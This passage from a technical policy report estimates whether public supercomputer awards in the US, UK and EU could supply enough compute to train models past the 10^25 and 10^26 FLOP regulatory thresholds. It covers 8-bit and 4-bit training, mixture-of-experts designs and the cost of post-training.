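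The average award must be far smaller than these donations. If NAIRR controlled all the time on the 1,800 H100-class equivalents and divided it equally among 360 new teams a year, roughly the pilot's rate so far, each team would get 44,000 H100-hours. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 200 times that, and the real average is lower because the machines have other users.

A team could still ask for more, since NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* stated in 2024 that requests had no defined upper limit, whether for one resource or several together. But a committee with members from every provider matches projects to machines and can reduce the amount. Reviewers also want evidence that the team can work at the scale it proposes, which would be hard to provide for a first run of this size.

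Dahan and colleagues give another condition that matters more here: a project must use its resources within 12 months. Vista, the fastest system on the list, would need 602 days to reach 10^25 FLOP in the middle case and 481 in the high case, with no other users. So **no single system on the January list could reach even the European threshold within the life of one award.**

### Could the whole pool reach 10^25 in a year?

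If NAIRR could use every GPU on the list all year, it would have 15.8 million H100-class hours, enough for 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the middle case and 1.2 × 10^25 in the low case. It would pass 10^25 after 203 days in the middle case and 310 days in the low case. Reaching 10^26 would take between 5.5 and 8.5 years.

But NAIRR gets only part of the machines' time. NSF also allocates time on some of them through ACCESS, its general computing programme for researchers. A single NAIRR project would need 56% of all the machines' hours in the middle case, or 85% in the low case, to reach 10^25 FLOP within a year.

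The pilot's early allocations were much smaller than that. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the first six resources had a combined 16-bit speed of 3.77 exaFLOP/s. It then converted the listed projects' hours into operations and got a total of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about what the whole pool could do in ten days at peak speed. That total assumes full utilization. In the middle case, the projects together would have done about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold.

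CSET left out 750,000 hours that NAIRR had not yet assigned to a particular system. If each was an hour on one H100, including them would raise the middle-case total to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of 10^25.

The pool's peak speed has fallen since then, because 87.5% of its 2024 capacity came from Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer that was due to close that October. The systems on the January 2026 list have a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.8 exaFLOP/s, less than half the earlier figure. But they are probably more useful for training, because three-quarters of that speed comes from H100-class chips, whereas Summit relied on 27,500 older GPUs and set aside only a limited part of its time for NAIRR.

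The current pool is spread over half a dozen centres, which makes a single training run difficult. Suppose a team used the 1,360 H100-class chips to train a model with 70 billion parameters. At the speed Apertus reached, the chips would process a batch of 16.8 million tokens in 17 seconds. The sites would then have to combine their results before the next step. At two bytes per parameter, each site would have to send 140 gigabytes, which would take 11 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the chips waited for the transfer every time, they would be idle for about 40% of the run.

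Training methods such as DiLoCo can reduce that delay by letting each site train separately for hundreds of steps before combining the results. The practical problems are harder to avoid. Each centre has its own software, queue and maintenance days, and their chips differ in speed. The team would also need large awards from all the centres at the same time.

Horizon, the new NSF machine in Texas, could make much of this unnecessary. Bruch quotes Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, as expecting the facility Horizon is part of to provide the computing that NAIRR users need for large-scale work. If NAIRR got time on chips as fast as Nvidia's GB200, every thousand would add about 2,500 H100-class equivalents, more than the whole January list, and would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 145 days in the middle case.

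### Awards on larger machines

INCITE, which awards time on Frontier and Aurora for very large research projects, is the US programme most likely to grant enough time for 10^25 FLOP. On Frontier, that would take 5.7 million node-hours in the middle case, or 8.2 million at the 22% utilization of the largest language-model test there. INCITE has usually divided up to 60% of each machine's time among several dozen projects. If 50 projects shared that part of Frontier equally, each would get about a million node-hours, between an eighth and a sixth of what 10^25 FLOP requires. Frontier could supply enough time for one project to reach 10^25 FLOP, but the project would need an exceptional award of between a ninth and a sixth of INCITE's time on the machine.

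The best usage figure for the UK's AI Research Resource is from before Isambard-AI was complete. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) reports that almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours on the 168 chips of phase 1 in the first months of 2025. That averages 1,700 GPU-hours per project, and the total is about 1/88 of what 10^25 FLOP would take. Phase 2 has 31 times as many chips. If awards grew in proportion, the average project would get 52,000 GPU-hours, still only about 1/170 of that requirement.

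In the EU, a company or researcher can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours through the "Fast Lane" for AI Factories, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. On H100-class chips, that is about 180 times too few to reach 10^25 FLOP. Bigger requests can go through a large-scale route, and the EU has given its largest AI awards through special calls and competitions.

The first of these competitions, the Large AI Grand Challenge, opened in November 2023. Four start-ups won a total of 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. The rules published by Cineca offered each winner 2 million hours. Even the total is not enough for 10^25 FLOP, because the chips are slow. Two million hours equal about 770,000 H100-class hours on LUMI and 630,000 on Leonardo, so each winner had between a fourteenth and an eleventh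 of the compute needed.

Multiverse Computing, the Spanish runner-up in fifth place, received 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5. The company's award provided slightly more computation than any winner's because MareNostrum 5 has H100s.

A larger award came in May 2024. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Breakthrough for generative AI research in Germany and Europe* (2024) announced 8.8 million H100 GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 for EuroLingua-GPT, a joint project with AI Sweden. That is almost exactly enough for 10^25 FLOP in the middle case, but would yield only 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the low case. However, the partners planned a family of models, from 7 billion to as many as 180 billion parameters, and the threshold applies to each model separately. To reach 10^25 FLOP with the largest model, they would have had to use nearly all the hours on it and train it on about 9 trillion tokens.

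Switzerland committed slightly more compute, which EPFL's *Apertus* puts at more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps. Used on a single model, 10 million hours would yield 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the middle case and 7.5 × 10^24 in the low case. The Swiss AI Initiative used about 6 million of them on the main Apertus run, which is why it came closer to 10^25 FLOP than any other project here. The rest went to the smaller Apertus, experiments and research on models for particular fields. With all 10 million hours and the same utilization, the team could have trained the larger model on about 25 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

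| Award | GPU-hours granted | H100-class hours | Times too small for 10^25, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI phase 1, average project | 1,700 | 1,700 | 5,200 |
| NAIRR, Baker's work on Lonestar | 5,000 | 1,600 | 5,600 |
| NAIRR, smallest award on Nvidia's cloud | 23,000 | 7,400–23,000 | 380–1,200 |
| EU Fast Lane, maximum | 50,000 | 16,000–50,000 | 180–560 |
| NAIRR, 32 Nvidia servers for three months | 550,000 | 170,000–550,000 | 16–50 |
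| First EU grand challenge, Leonardo | 2 million | 630,000 | 14 |
| First EU grand challenge, LUMI | 2 million | 770,000 | 11 |
| Multiverse Computing, MareNostrum 5 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 11 |
| INCITE, equal share of Frontier (estimate) | 4 million | 1.5 million | 6 |
| EuroLingua-GPT | 8.8 million | 8.8 million | just enough |
| Swiss AI Initiative | over 10 million | over 10 million | enough |

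In the middle case, the Swiss award is still almost nine times too small for the American threshold of 10^26.

### The EU's 400-billion-parameter challenge

The EU is now paying for a model that sounds as if it must take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. In February, the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which asked for a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June, it selected the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The planned model has about 500 billion parameters and is expected in 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, 2026).

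The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, which EuroHPC JU (2026) says the winner can use on one or more machines. Domyn (2026) calls it one of the largest AI computing allocations the EU has ever granted. Whether it is enough for 10^25 FLOP depends on what "capacity" means. JUPITER, LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and Leonardo have a combined 16-bit peak of 36.6 exaFLOP/s, and 2.5% of that for a year is worth 8.1 million H100-class hours, a little less than EuroLingua-GPT received. Other readings give quite different totals:

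| What the 2.5% refers to | H100-class hours | High case, FLOP | Middle case, FLOP | Low case, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the four machines | 8.1 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^24 |
| Only half of that time, if the EU controls half | 4.1 million | 5.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GPU-hours on the four machines, all used on JUPITER | 11.8 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
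| Speed of the four machines plus IT4LIA for the full year | 12.5 million | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^24 |

The award is therefore close to the threshold, and on the most straightforward reading it falls slightly short in the middle case.

The model's design probably matters more. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would pass 10^25 FLOP after 4.2 trillion tokens, and one with 500 billion after 3.3 trillion. That isn't much text by current standards. 葉 reports that Domyn used 13 trillion tokens to train its 4-billion-parameter model on Leonardo. Training a dense 500-billion-parameter model on the same amount would take 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and 34 million GPU-hours in the middle case, four times the first estimate of the award. With only the hours in that estimate, the dense model could be trained on about six tokens per parameter, below the usual starting point of 20.

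EUROPA is therefore much more likely to be a mixture of experts, a design the Commission encouraged. If it used 40 billion parameters per token, training on 13 trillion tokens would take only 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.7 million GPU-hours. To reach 10^25 FLOP, it would need either 42 trillion tokens or, with 13 trillion, about 128 billion parameters per token. EUROPA could end up below the Commission's threshold for systemic risk, even though the Commission chose it to compete with the leading American and Chinese models.

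The EUROPA consortium could pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold without being disqualified, but it would have to take on the AI Act's extra duties. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists full compliance with the Act among the conditions.

### Can a team combine several awards?

Combining awards helps less than one would expect from the GPU-hour totals. The five awards from the first EU grand challenge total 8.8 million GPU-hours, the same as EuroLingua-GPT received. But if two of the four main winners used LUMI and two used Leonardo, that total is equivalent to only 3.6 million H100-class hours, about two-fifths of what 10^25 FLOP takes in the middle case.

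A team training one model can use awards more easily one after another than at the same time. It trains on the first machine until the hours run out, copies the latest checkpoint to the second and continues there. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a checkpoint with everything needed to resume training takes up about a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in under two minutes. Adapting the software to the second machine would take far longer, perhaps months if the two machines use different makes of chip. Training also has to pause if the team hasn't won the second award by the time the first ends. The compute from both machines still counts towards the European threshold.

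*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists among the lessons of NAIRR's first year that "consortia may be needed for the largest scales". The largest awards at that point came from collaborations with industry and the Energy Department. Some teams already hold more than one award, but they don't necessarily use them for a single model. A group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory won two NAIRR allocations and planned to fine-tune and test models for the energy transition and for running supercomputers more efficiently.

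OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium building open language models, uses supercomputers in Finland, Spain, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands without joining them into one machine. The project has separate efforts for small-scale experiments, synthetic data, a model with 9 billion parameters and another with 32 billion.

Dividing the work this way avoids the slow links between sites, but exploratory experiments and published synthetic data need not count towards the legal total, and the two models count separately. A consortium could therefore use well over 8.8 million H100-class hours without any of its models reaching 10^25 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, three and a half times as many as Apertus did.

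## How do lower-precision arithmetic and post-training change the time?

The times so far assume that all the compute goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and that the chips use 16-bit arithmetic. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would cut JUPITER's middle-case time to 10^25 FLOP from 15.5 days to about 12. Later stages of training take longer for the same compute, because the model generates much of its own training text, and chips generate text at a small fraction of their peak speed. On Alps, the last 3 × 10^24 FLOP before the European threshold would take 10 days if used for pretraining, but about 27 days if used for synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

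### How 8-bit and 4-bit training work

Circuits that multiply shorter numbers need less space and power, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Shorter numbers also take up less memory, so the chip can fetch more of them per second. The GH200's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the GB200, can also calculate in 4 bits, at about four times their 16-bit peak speed.

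The drawback is that short numbers can represent few values. The usual 4-bit format has only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Training software compensates by dividing the numbers into blocks of 16 or 32 and storing a shared scale factor for each block. If the largest number in a block is 12, the scale factor can be 2, and the software stores the 12 as a 6. A 5 in the same block becomes 2.5, which the format lacks, so the software stores a 2 or a 3. Always rounding the same way would let errors build up over many steps, so some training recipes round up or down at random, which tends to cancel the errors out.

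Only the large matrix multiplications use the lower-precision format, and more sensitive steps stay in 16 or 32 bits. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that 91% of the operations for a model with 7 billion parameters can run in 8 bits. If those ran twice as fast and the rest didn't change, training would be 1.8 times as fast.

### Measured speed-ups

Real training gains much less than that. The closest measurement for JUPITER comes from Alps, which has the same chips. EPFL's technical report on Apertus describes switching to 8 bits late in the training of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Speed rose from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU, a gain of 26%. But after another 300 billion tokens, the model's prediction error had risen substantially, so the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued in 16 bits. It later got more stable results in separate experiments by rearranging some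 of the model's layers.

Other tests show why the gain is small. *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026) reports that, in training a robot-control model on eight GPUs, individual matrix multiplications ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast in 8 bits, but training as a whole sped up by only 13%. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports a gain of 15% per training step on the MI300A, the chip in El Capitan. The GPU had to run 1.65 times as many small programs in each step, largely to convert numbers between formats. The model also learned less per step, though the researchers had not tuned the 8-bit recipe. A 15% gain would cut El Capitan's low-case time to 10^25 FLOP from 13 days to 11.

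*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports 15% higher utilization for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, and *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports gains of 4% to 19%. The *LLMQ* tests reached about 50%, but on consumer graphics cards.

*Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025), by Nvidia researchers, quotes a doubling of arithmetic speed for 8-bit over 16-bit on Blackwell chips. Its main test simulated the new 8-bit format on older chips, so it could not show how much time the format would save. The test did show that an 8-billion-parameter model could learn about as well from 15 trillion tokens in the 8-bit format as in 16 bits.

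Four-bit training is faster but makes the model somewhat less accurate. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) compared several 4-bit methods on the GB200 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Nvidia's standard 4-bit software raised the speed by 47%, from 18,800 tokens per second per GPU at 16-bit to 27,600. Hu's fastest custom software reached 37,900, about twice the 16-bit speed, compared with a theoretical maximum of four times. In Hu's longer training runs, the 4-bit models finished with a prediction error 0.9% to 2.1% higher than the 16-bit model's.

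Nvidia has also trained a larger model, with 12 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens at 4-bit precision. It nearly matched an 8-bit version but was slightly worse at coding, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). That run still used far less compute than either threshold, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) cautions that its comparison of 4-bit recipes may not hold for larger production runs.

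### JUPITER in 8 bits

The European Commission counts every operation equally, so a faster format changes when a run reaches the threshold but not how many FLOP a given model needs. Repeating the main Apertus run would take 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP in either format. In the middle case, JUPITER would finish it in 8.3 days instead of 10.5 if the 26% speed gain on Alps applied to the whole run.

With the same gain, these would be JUPITER's times in days:

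| Case | 10^25, 16-bit | 10^25, 8-bit (measured gain) | 10^25, full doubling | 10^26, 16-bit | 10^26, 8-bit (measured gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 124 | 98 |
| Middle | 15.5 | 12.3 | 7.8 | 155 | 123 |
| Low | 23.7 | 18.7 | 11.8 | 237 | 187 |

The gain is about as large as the difference between the middle and high cases. It might be smaller on the whole machine, because chips there spend more time waiting for the network and 8-bit multiplication doesn't shorten those waits.

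In the middle case, the 8-bit run would use 40% of JUPITER's 16-bit peak, or 20% of its 8-bit peak. A team estimating its compute from hardware records would double the estimate if it multiplied the 8-bit peak by 40%, and could notify the Commission of a model that was only halfway to the threshold.

JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI can't calculate in 4 bits, but the gigafactories probably will. In the middle case, an expanded Lot 2 site with the minimum number of GB300s would take 66 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The gains that Hu measured would cut that to 45 days with Nvidia's standard software, or 33 with the fastest custom version, if they held up on 22,000 chips.

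### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. It therefore needs fewer FLOP for the same text, so a model of a given size is less likely to reach a threshold. It also often runs at lower utilization, so any given number of FLOP takes longer.

Beam, an open model that Reflection released in November 2026, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, most of its layers have 256 experts and use eight of them for each token. Training it on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A dense model of the same total size would have needed 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the same text, 21 times as much. Beam would have to train on about 71 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

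Reflection used 6,144 GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days. Dividing the job's FLOP by what those chips could have done at peak in that time gives a calendar utilization of about 13%, well below the low case and the 21% that Beam reached in steady running. The job recovered from 103 interruptions, and a typical restart lost about an hour because the job took a while to get back up to speed.

At 13% utilization, JUPITER would take 38 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times as long as in the middle case. But it would finish Beam's pretraining in 13 days, while the dense model of the same size would take 111 days even at 32% utilization.

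The mixture-of-experts design partly explains the low utilization. In almost every layer, the software must send each token's data to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then collect the results. Each expert also processes only a small part of the text, which makes its matrix multiplications smaller and less efficient. Reflection kept the traffic between experts inside racks of 72 GPUs joined by very fast links. On JUPITER, such links join only the four chips in a node, so much of this traffic would use the slower main network.

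Still, a mixture of experts can run at more than 13%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same kind of design, reached 39% on H100-class chips, with some help from 8-bit arithmetic. Beam's newer chips are harder to use fully, whatever the model. No large European public machine has a comparable result yet, and Coles and colleagues say CSCS is still evaluating how well such models would run on Alps.

### Why post-training is slow

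Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model then makes new attempts with the updated parameters.

Most of the time goes into generating the attempts. A model can read a prompt in parallel, but it has to write its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. If the chip writes many answers at once, it can use each fetch for all of them, but it still spends most of its time waiting for memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works through an example in which Nvidia's H20 writes 64 answers at once. Even when the chip uses 80% of its memory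 speed, it does only 12% of the arithmetic it could. The H20's memory is unusually fast relative to its arithmetic, so by the same calculation a GH200 would use only 3% or 4% of its 16-bit peak.

*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports a similar range, 3% to 10% of peak, in tests of three small audio-language models on an H100 with efficient software. For planning, *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) assumes a much higher 30% for generating text on an H100 and 45% for reading prompts.

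Waiting for the model's slowest attempts wastes more time. During Beam's reinforcement learning, half of the attempts finished within about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. In about one in five training steps, at least one attempt took over six hours. Reflection avoided most of the waiting by letting the model continue generating while the training chips updated it.

In simpler systems, the chips that finish early sit idle. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step. Its own tests, with shorter answers, gave 49% to 58%. Running generation and training on separate servers doesn't remove the imbalance. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used 20 servers to generate text and 8 to train for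 its larger reasoning model, and the training servers still spent 75% of their time waiting.

The total machine time for post-training varies widely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final post-training of that Olmo model took 97,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1.1 million for the earlier stages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records only 763 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning out of about 53,000. Beam's reinforcement learning used up to 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as its pretraining.

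Those hours probably added far fewer FLOP than pretraining did. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it (*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026)). If Beam's 100 million attempts averaged 50,000 tokens and Reflection trained on all of them, the total would be about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the pretraining total. Once reinforcement learning begins, GPU-hours are therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to a threshold.

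### From 7 × 10^24 to 10^25 on Alps

Suppose a public laboratory has pretrained a dense model with 70 billion parameters using 7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the main Apertus run. It then uses the model to write 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, keeps the best 2 trillion for training and doesn't publish any of it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate all 8 trillion tokens counts toward the total. Generating each token takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, and training on each token the laboratory keeps takes 4.2 × 10^11. Together, generation and training add 1.96 × 10^24 FLOP.

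The laboratory could make up the remaining 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP with reinforcement learning. The attempts the model generates during reinforcement learning are also private training data, so they almost certainly count toward the total. If the model trains on every attempt, it would need about 1.9 trillion tokens to make up the remainder.

The next table uses assumed utilization rates of 32% for training, 10% for generating the synthetic text and 3% for generating the reinforcement-learning attempts. The last rate is lower because more chips sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. At these rates, generation takes 78% of the reinforcement-learning time, which is consistent with earlier measurements that Gholipour and colleagues cite.

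| Stage | Tokens | FLOP | Days on all of Alps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | – | 7.00 × 10^24 | 23.8 |
| Generating synthetic text | 8 trillion | 1.12 × 10^24 | 12.2 |
| Training on the best quarter | 2 trillion | 0.84 × 10^24 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 1.9 trillion | 0.26 × 10^24 | 9.4 |
| Reinforcement learning: training on them | 1.9 trillion | 0.78 × 10^24 | 2.7 |
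| Total | | 1.00 × 10^25 | 51 |

Any compute beyond this would take the model past 10^25 FLOP. The stages after pretraining add 27 days, or 71 days on the 4,096 GPUs that Apertus used. These estimates depend heavily on how fast the chips generate text. The extra stages would take 11 days at 30% utilization for all generation and 56 days at 3%.

Synthetic data is much more likely than reinforcement learning to push a public model over the threshold. The 1.9 trillion tokens in this example are about a hundred times the number Morrison and colleagues report for the training side of the larger Olmo model's reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter model with as many tokens as Olmo used would add about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning on 1.9 trillion tokens would also be difficult to run on Alps. Coles and colleagues describe the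 software as immature, and their long runs lasted 18 to 24 hours.

A public supercomputer can already generate large amounts of synthetic data. The Olmo team used 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier for this, counting each MI250X as two GPUs. Based on peak speed, that is equivalent to about 940,000 H100-hours, compared with 1.5 million H100-hours for all the final Olmo 3 training runs.

The laboratory could also stay below the threshold by publishing its synthetic text, because the compute used to generate it need not count. The counted total would then fall to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, although Alps would have done the same work. Using an 8-billion-parameter model to write the text would have a similar effect, because generating 8 trillion tokens would then take only about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

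### Which factors matter most?

The choice between a dense model and a mixture of experts matters most, because it can determine whether a model reaches a threshold at all. The other factors change how long a given number of FLOP takes. In order of size, the effects are:

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts instead of a dense model of the same total size | 21 times fewer FLOP for the same text, for Beam |
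| Lower utilization, if a mixture of experts runs at Beam's rate | 2.5 times as long as the middle case |
| 4-bit arithmetic, on the newest chips only | 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
| Synthetic data and reinforcement learning for the last 30% of the FLOP | 1.5 times as long, with a range of 1.0 to 2.3 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | usually 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast |

Some of these effects can partly offset each other. If a mixture of experts ran on JUPITER at Beam's rate and gained the same 15% from 8-bit arithmetic as Ling-1T, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 33 days.
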